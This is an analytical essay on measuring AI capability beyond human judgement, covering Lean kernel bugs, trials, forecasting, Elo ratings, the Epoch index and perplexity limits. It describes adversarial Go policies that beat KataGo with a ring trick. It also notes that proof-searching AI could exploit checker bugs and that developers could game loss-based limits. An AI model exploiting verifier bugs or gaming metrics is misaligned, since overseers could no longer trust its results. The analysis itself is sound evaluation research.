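A correct Lean proof does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorised the expression wrongly, but the model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For one estimate, the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code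 uses five. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the written proof have to check that step themselves.

Critics can make the opposite mistake and reject a valid proof because its contents look strange. Nielsen noticed that a condition in the Riemann proof, meant to express geometry, was defined as simply "True", and concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller confirmed the observation but not the conclusion. A valid proof that 5 = 2 + 3 stays valid if its author inserts a pointless line. Schiller also confirmed that the final statement is the standard one from Lean's mathematical library and that the proof uses only the library's usual three axioms.

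### Who checks the checker?

A soundness bug is a fault that lets the kernel accept a false statement. Even one is serious, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel written by another programmer in a different language.

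The two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of certain definitions. Nanoda inspected that part but failed to check a name elsewhere. The proof contained an invalid expression in the part that Lean did not inspect, written in a form that the old version of nanoda accepted. Lean's developers fixed their bug within an hour of the report.

Independence has a limit here that did not arise in comparing clocks and kilograms. Suppose two kernels each accept one in a million randomly faulty proofs, and their errors are independent. Only one in a trillion would get past both, but that rate offers little protection against someone who searches for a faulty proof that does. An AI system trained to produce accepted proofs is also searching, and could find such a proof without anyone intending it. As of *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had seen no AI agent try to exploit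 Lean's bugs unless asked to.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned the value of independent checkers and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had passed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the errors were found in a deliberate search for bugs. The release notes in *The Lean Language Reference*, by Lean's developer, Lean FRO, also describe a later bug that let through a false proof, which nanoda accepted too.

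Lean's developers have since added stronger checks. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces four additional kernels, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that the rules it enforces cannot produce a contradiction. Claude models wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the Riemann proof.

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof, however, so the chain of checks still ends there. The proof also assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians adopt axioms by agreement, much as metrologists adopted the prototype kilogram, but axioms, unlike the definition of a unit, could turn out to contradict each other. The main evidence that the axioms of set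 theory do not is that mathematicians have used them for a long time without finding a contradiction.

Reservoir, Lean's package directory, lists the assumptions behind one tool for checking untrusted proofs. Among other things, the tool assumes that the imported code is trustworthy, that the proof cannot escape the restricted environment where it runs, and that at least one of two kernels is correct. The list resembles a clock's uncertainty budget, but it gives no probability that each assumption is false, so nobody can use it to calculate the probability that a proof is wrong.

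The software around the kernel can also fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. A benchmark that counted such reports would have credited systems with proofs that did not exist.

### Cancers that appear later

Most questions have no formal proof, but later events reveal the answers to some of them. Two radiologists may both miss a cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If the cancer causes symptoms before the next screening, a doctor takes a tissue sample and a laboratory identifies the cancer. The laboratory does not have to be better than the radiologists at reading mammograms.

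*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that used these later diagnoses. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in later cancers is evidence about the screening.

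| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The share of cancers found at screening rose by 6.7 percentage points, mostly because the AI-supported group had more detected cancers rather than fewer missed ones. With its 338 detected cancers and the comparison group's 93 later ones, the share would have been 78.4%. If all 76 extra detected cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number of later cancers should have fallen to about 17, but it fell only to 82. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower-growing. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm, and only longer follow-up can show which.

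The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is the better check, but there were too few cases to draw a firm conclusion. The rate was 12% lower with AI support. The difference was 11 cases, with a standard error of about √(82 + 93) = 13, so chance could easily explain it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of this size, a trial would need about 570,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as this one had.

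The delay is another problem for measuring AI progress. The trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, but its full results came out in 2026, by which time developers had newer systems. The trial also tested radiologists working with AI, so it did not measure the AI's accuracy on its own.

### Forecasts that events will settle

A forecast is easier to score, because anyone can see later whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is:

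q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error. The second depends only on how unpredictable the event is, which nobody knows. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on a fair coin toss, so a Brier score does not show how good a forecaster is unless one knows how unpredictable the events were. But if two forecasters answer the same questions, the second term is the same for both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so an evaluator can show that one forecaster is better without knowing any true probabilities.

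Telling two forecasters apart by their scores can take hundreds of questions. Suppose each event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected scores differ by only 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The gap reaches twice its standard error after about 340 questions. More are needed if many of the questions depend on the same event, such as an election or market crash.

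ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows when the systems respond. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, this gap of 0.020 would mean that GPT-4.5's probabilities were typically off by about 14 percentage points. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a baseline for measuring progress and do not describe current systems.

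A forecasting benchmark would still work if AI systems were better than every human forecaster, because forecasts are scored against what happens. Evaluators have to control what the systems can see. A system with access to betting odds can copy them and score well with little forecasting ability of its own. Testing a system on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but its training data or a search engine may contain the answers.

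### When the laboratory's answer is uncertain too

Even a physical measurement can be an unreliable reference. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the positions of the atoms in a folded protein. Researchers usually check its predictions against a structure that a laboratory has worked out by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein. The X-rays do not show the atoms directly, so researchers build a model that fits the X-ray data, and that model can contain errors.

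*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) reports a median difference of 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) between predictions and laboratory structures. Two laboratory structures of the same protein from different kinds of crystal typically differed by 0.6 ångströms. If each contributes equally and independently to that difference, each contributes about 0.6/√2 = 0.42 ångströms. The prediction then contributes roughly √(1.0² − 0.42²), or 0.9 ångströms. Even a perfect prediction would differ from a laboratory structure by about 0.42 ångströms, so these comparisons will become less useful as predictions improve.

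Researchers can get past this limit by checking predictions against the measurements used to produce the reference answers. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with maps made from crystal X-ray data without using the laboratories' finished models. The laboratory models matched the maps clearly better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

The result was different for structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. AlphaFold's worst results in a 2020 competition were on NMR structures, and either its predictions or the reference structures could have been at fault. Fowler and Williamson (2022) investigated this in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* by comparing the stiffness of predicted and laboratory structures with stiffness estimated from the NMR signals.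 They found that AlphaFold tended to be more accurate than the laboratory structures, except for some flexible proteins. If AlphaFold were scored only on agreement with those laboratory structures, many of its better answers would count as errors.

### Comparing the anchors

| Anchor | What it covers | Delay | Main cost | How a score could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Claims that someone can state formally | Minutes to days | Writing definitions and proofs in code | An easier statement, or a bug in the checker |
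| Patient outcomes | Decisions with a recorded later result | Years | Very large randomised groups | Gains on the recorded outcome that do not help patients |
| Forecasts | Events with a clear deadline | Days to years | Hundreds of unrelated questions | Copied odds or leaked answers |
| Laboratory measurements | Quantities that instruments can record | Weeks to years | Equipment and skilled work | Answers already in the training data, or errors in the reference |

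Games also settle their own results, but a win depends on the strength of the opponent.

Proof checking is fast and the most reliable of the four checks, but it covers the narrowest range of tasks. Even within mathematics, its coverage is uneven. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a proof that needs a certain simple calculation to be fast. Any expert can see that it is, but proving this in Lean for a formal model of a computer is very complicated. AI systems are making this easier, and OpenAI released a Lean proof of a related kind of result while that post was still in draft. Large proofs are also harder to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the Xena Project needed a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it.

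Checks that do not depend on judgement, such as proofs and later events, cover few of the things people want from AI. They cannot show that a legal argument is fair or a summary is clear. A system could improve greatly at proving theorems without improving at legal argument or summarising, so a gain on a task that has such a check is reliable evidence about that task but much weaker evidence about capability in general.

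### One solved problem gives no rate

When an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, the proof shows that the system has the capability, because it had no answer key to copy and did not have to persuade a judge. But the proof alone does not show how often the system succeeds or how much better it is than its predecessor.

The success rate depends on the number of failures, which developers often leave out. Ten solved problems could be all of ten attempts or 1% of a thousand. After OpenAI released ten proofs in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

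Repeating a successful attempt helps only a little in measuring a system's overall capability. *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (ypyl, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model that settled a question about distances between points reached the proof again in up to 48% of attempts when given more computing time. That rate covers one problem, chosen because the model had already solved it. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of solving each of 50 problems and no chance of solving 50 others. If it tries each problem once, it will solve about ten. Repeated attempts at those ten will succeed about 20% of the time, although its average success rate across all 100 problems is 10%.

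The difficulty of an open problem is also uncertain. Mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American, points out that a reputation for difficulty can discourage experts from working on a problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people made little progress on the distance question because they believed the conjecture, which the AI disproved. Some "open" problems have already been solved. Olson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving ten of them when it had found existing answers online.

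The achievement also belongs to the whole set-up, not just the model. The proof Sutherland discussed came from a prompt with instructions to divide the work among up to 64 agents. An older model with the same prompt and budget might have succeeded too, so the proof is not evidence of a capability gain unless someone tests this.

Evaluators can measure a gain by fixing a list of formal statements in advance, giving the old and new systems the same budget, and counting every attempt. If the old system proves 30 of 500 statements and the new one proves 60, the new system is better at proving statements like those, and no judge has to understand the proofs. It would be wrong to call the new system twice as capable, because the scores might have been 330 and 360 on a list with more easy statements.

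## Can systems be measured only against one another?

A chess game produces a result without anyone judging the moves, so people can rank programs that play far better than any person by having them play one another. Researchers have extended this idea to AI systems in general by treating each test as an opponent. The resulting scales measure differences between systems but have no natural zero, and a system's place on them depends on which opponents or tests it has faced.

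### Ratings from wins and losses

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Player A's expected share of the points against player B is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 76%, a lead of 400 to 91%, and a lead of 1,000 to 99.7%.

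Chess organisations usually adjust a player's rating after each game by a multiple of the difference between the actual and expected score. If the multiple is 20 and a player with an expected score of 0.76 wins, the player's rating rises by 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points. If the player loses, it falls by 15.2 points. A statistician who has all the results can instead find the set of ratings that best fits them.

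The formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player has a strength s and the odds that A beats B are s(A)/s(B). A player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of s, so every 120 points doubles the odds of winning.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 to every rating changes no prediction. Players rated 2,800 and 2,600 should get the same results against each other as players rated 300 and 100, and the ratio between two ratings has no meaning. Ratings can therefore support the claim that one player is better than another, and by how much in winning odds, but not that either player is good.

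### Chess engines beyond human play

David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* describes how the measurement of chess programs had to change. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and their grades would have ranked programs well for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the winning ones. About ten years later, every serious program was better than the best human players, and human grades would have been meaningless.

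Games against people would not have helped much either. In 100 games, a grandmaster would average about 0.3 points against an engine rated 1,000 points higher and 0.03 against one rated 1,400 points higher. The grandmaster would lose nearly every game to both, so could not tell which was stronger. If the two engines played each other 100 times, the stronger one would average 91 points.

A chain of such matches can measure a gain far beyond human play. Suppose a developer releases five new versions of an engine, and each scores 76% against the one before. The last version is then 1,000 rating points above the original. If the original was as good as the world champion, the last version should score 99.7% against the champion, and nobody has to understand its moves to measure this. The same method can also reveal a lack of progress. Manheim notes that people know from engine matches that programs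 did not become far better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The rating gap between two engines depends partly on the conditions of play. Top engines draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so testers often start from openings that favour one side and have each engine play both sides. More games then end in a win, and the stronger engine's lead grows. The engines usually stay in the same order, but a 50-point lead under one set of openings may be larger or smaller under another.

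### How error builds up along a chain

Every match in a chain has its own sampling error. If each of the five matches above has a standard error of 10 rating points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is:

√(5 × 10²) = 22

An uncertainty of 22 points is small compared with a gain of 1,000. If there were no draws, a chain of close matches would reach that precision with about 1,650 games per match, or about 8,300 in all. A direct match between the first and last versions would need about 19,000 games, because the weaker engine would win only three in a thousand.

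Errors in the same direction add up faster than random errors. If a developer tunes each version to exploit its predecessor's weaknesses, each match might overstate the general improvement by 10 points, and the total over five matches would be 50 points too high. Playing more games would not reduce this error.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to a trick

The chain also assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will beat weaker ones. Go provides the best-known exception. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. It beat KataGo in more than 97% of their games. By the Elo formula, that made it about 600 points stronger than KataGo, so no person should have been able to beat it. Yet it did not play Go well, and amateurs could beat an early version.

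Its later version won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to escape, even when it examined up to ten million positions per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the follow-up to *Adversarial Policies*, reports that newly trained attackers could still beat them. One used a different trick, which made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones, and won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 at a fairly low search setting. Another used the ring again and won 56% against a network from May 2024 that searched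 far more deeply. These results are more than two years old, and later networks may resist better.

A high rating against one population of opponents does not guarantee strength against another. KataGo's rating correctly predicted its results against the programs and people it normally played, but none of them had looked for this weakness, so the rating did not reflect it.

Evaluators can test for such cycles if enough pairs have played. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around any loop of three players must multiply to 1, like the ratios of three clock frequencies:

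odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C) × odds(C beats A) = 1

Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Each win rate gives odds of 9 to 1, so the product of the odds is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. The best-fitting ratings for these players are equal, so they predict a 50% win rate in every match, when the actual rate is 90% for one player. Testers cannot detect this problem in a chain whose first and last members never play each other.

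### When no contest decides

Manheim argues that ratings work for chess because the rules decide who wins, and that they fail in domains without such a contest. If an AI system detected cancers that no radiologist could see on a scan, later diagnoses could confirm its findings, provided that someone checked. Treatment advice is harder to verify. A system might recommend a drug that would work better than the doctors' choice but that they consider unsuitable. They would reject the advice, so no outcome would show that it was right.

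A judge can compare two medical answers by picking the better one, and some public leaderboards rate AI systems from millions of such votes. They use the same arithmetic as chess ratings, but a judge, rather than the rules of the game, decides who wins. If users prefer confident answers, the system that gives the most confident answers will rise in the rankings. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking makes the judge's task easier by asking only about specific errors.

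Manheim's conclusion that people "won't know" when AI becomes superhuman in most domains is too strong where proofs or later events can show which answers are correct. But the core of the argument holds, because combining a judge's verdicts into ratings cannot make them more accurate than the judge if the judge's errors consistently favour one side.

### Treating questions as opponents

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, applies the same idea to tests. Each question has a difficulty b, each test-taker has an ability θ, and the chance of a correct answer is:

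P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the Elo formula with a question as the opponent. The extra number a, called the discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a = 1, one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

Item response theory estimates the abilities of systems and the difficulties of questions together, by finding the values that best match the results, so nobody needs to know the difficulties in advance. A question is rated as hard if able systems fail it, and a system is rated as able if it answers hard questions. But an answer key still decides which answers are correct, so mistakes in the key carry over into the estimates.

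The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It treats a whole benchmark as a single question and replaces the chance of success with the system's score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

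Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if a system has been tested on both. For example, suppose that α = 1 for an easy benchmark and a hard one, and that one system scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Its capability is then 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 3 units apart. If an old system scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a new system scores 50% on the hard one, the new system is 3 units more capable, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

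Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those systems do little to link the benchmarks on a common scale. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks quality-adjusted prices for AI services, builds a similar scale more cautiously. It first fits ten benchmarks that link older and newer systems and still distinguish between recent ones, then adds the rest.

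### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Like Elo ratings, the capability scale has an arbitrary zero, and its unit is arbitrary too. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch sets both the zero and the unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, which makes GPT-5's score 15% higher. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, where zero is the difficulty of one particular benchmark, the same systems have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, a difference of 46%. The percentages depend on where zero is set, so neither measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

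The table gives some of Epoch AI's scores from the summer of 2026.

| System | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | April 2023 | 54 | 33–72 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153 | 152–155 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |

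The two fixed scores have no uncertainty because they are set by definition, as the mass of the prototype kilogram was. The intervals around the other scores tend to widen with distance from these two, because errors accumulate along the joins. The intervals are widest for weak systems with few informative scores.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch had just changed its statistical method, as described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The new method gives the probability that one system is more capable than another. For example, Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved scores for systems stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

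Scores can also change when Epoch adds results. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, had earlier given Astra a score of 166. The 3-point change is small compared with the gap between GPT-5 and Astra, but it is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead. The ranking of systems a few points apart is therefore much less certain than the long-run rise in scores.

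Scores near 100% are especially hard to convert into capabilities. No finite capability gives exactly 100% on the curve, so the conversion has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a system 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement score affects the revised index. A faulty answer key can instead make capability look too low. A system that is always right might score 93.5% on MMLU, which converts to only 2.7 units. Harder benchmarks can correct this if their answer keys are sound.

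### Has progress accelerated?

The index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best available systems gained 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that the rate rose from about 8 index points a year to about 15. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

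The finding depends on which gains count as equal. On a curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues chose the curve because it is simple and scores tend to follow it roughly. A different S-shaped curve could fit about as well and keep the systems in much the same order, but space them differently.

Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a system's METR time horizon rises roughly linearly with its capability score. Their average trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to multiplying the horizon by about 7.6 each year. The same progress is therefore steady when measured by capability score and exponential when measured by time horizon, and the benchmark results do not show which scale is the right measure of capability.

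An acceleration could appear on any scale by chance. Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to simulated data with steady progress and, on average, detected an acceleration 38% of the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stronger test, fitting eight types of curve to earlier data and comparing how well they predicted later results. Three of four measures favoured an acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A straight line best fitted the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, but this had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

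The three measures that agree are not independent, because they cover many of the same systems, the mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics. Epoch points out that developers can train for these subjects because answers are easy to check automatically, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

A change in the mix of benchmarks could also make measured progress accelerate. Suppose systems gain 10 points a year in mathematics and 2 in writing. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 points a year. If newer benchmarks raise the weight of mathematics to 80%, the index rises by 8.4 points a year, although the systems are improving no faster. Reasoning models and benchmarks that need long reasoning became common at about the same time, so this could explain some of the measured acceleration. There is good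 evidence that progress in programming and mathematics has sped up, but much weaker evidence that the growth rate of general capability has doubled.

A rise in the best score can also hide differences between companies. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer finds that the pace of improvement about doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's only in late 2025. Anthropic's change is visible in Epoch's public index, without Anthropic's internal version. If this reading is right, the two companies made similar transitions at different times, and the pace of progress at the frontier did not double twice.

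### One number for several abilities

The index assumes that a single number can describe a system's capability. Systems that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' model explains 81% of the variation on average. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how outdated the AI models in academic papers are, repeated part of its analysis with a rival index, and the direction of two of its results stayed the same.

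The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and several did worse than predicted on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph test. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that needed two numbers to explain most of the variation in scores. One was close to general capability, and the other distinguished systems that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

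When systems are compared on two abilities, their overall order depends on how the abilities are weighted. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. In Lee's earlier breakdown, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The 99% accounts for uncertainty about each system's place on the common scale, but it doesn't show which system is better at a particular task. A company choosing a system to write software may be better off with Fable 5.1.

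## Could prediction of text serve as a common unit of capability?

Capability indices depend on which benchmarks they include, and researchers have to replace benchmarks that systems have mastered. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers compare their models by how well the models predict text. This requires no annotators, because the text shows which word came next. Such a score could give developers a common unit, but it is much less clear that it would measure capability.

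### Scoring a prediction

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and rewards reinforce whatever worked. *Pretraining loss* is the model's average error in predicting text that was not in its training data, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

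Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability, but only the probability of "chocolate" counts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 20%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. Then:

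loss = −(ln 0.20 + ln 0.50 + ln 0.05) / 3 = 1.77

If the model had given "chocolate" a 10% probability, the loss would have been 1.54. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.77 gives a perplexity of about 6, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a document gives the number 1,000,000,016,000,000,063 and then its two factors. The writer could have started with the factors and multiplied them, but a model can predict them reliably only if it can factor the number. A model's prediction score can therefore keep improving after the model has overtaken the people who wrote the text. But people also write false statements and faulty programs, and a model improves its score by predicting those mistakes.

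Some of the surprise is unavoidable. If a document reports the result of a fair coin toss, a model that gives each side 50% has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and no model can do better. One that gives heads 60% has an expected loss of 0.714. In general:

expected loss = unpredictability of the text + shortfall of the model

The unpredictability of a text adds the same amount to every model's loss, so it cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's, as it does with the Brier scores of two forecasters. We can therefore use loss to tell which of two models predicts a text better, even though nobody knows how close either is to the best possible score.

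### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a set of the company's internal source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the capabilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss. The table adds the typical probability that a model gave to the actual next token, which is e^(−loss).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Associated capabilities |
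|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Transformative, but not yet known |

Pachocki argues that task-specific benchmarks soon become too easy, while loss has remained a consistent measure for years and has reliably indicated new capabilities. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's chat system. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar burst of discoveries as early as 2027, and doubts that methods for monitoring AI would keep up.

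Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a specified milestone, such as having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

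The table matches capabilities to losses after the fact, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 to 153 over the same period. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after the first stage, which the loss does not measure. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, and OpenAI states in its announcement that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

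### Equal loss, unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. A loss of 0.8 at Anthropic could mean better or worse prediction than 0.8 at OpenAI.

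Kaplan's main objection is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

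A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The table also gives some support to Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 uses the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. Loss may track capability fairly well among models with similar training after the first stage, though one pair of models is not enough to show this.

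Anthropic's index also has weaknesses as a reference. *Epoch AI*, an online page about the research organisation, says the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the answer keys for those internal benchmarks, and too few results link them to public benchmarks to make Anthropic's scores comparable with Epoch's. But Kaplan's objection does not depend on Anthropic's benchmarks, because the public index also rose while OpenAI's loss barely moved.

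Kaplan also warns that a company could get around a limit at almost no cost by changing the training or the test format in ways that raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

A much smaller change would be enough. Suppose that one common token makes up 1 in 200 tokens of the test, and that a model would normally give it a probability of 50%. If the developer trains the model to give it one in a million instead, the average loss rises by:

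ln(0.5 / 0.000001) / 200 = 0.066

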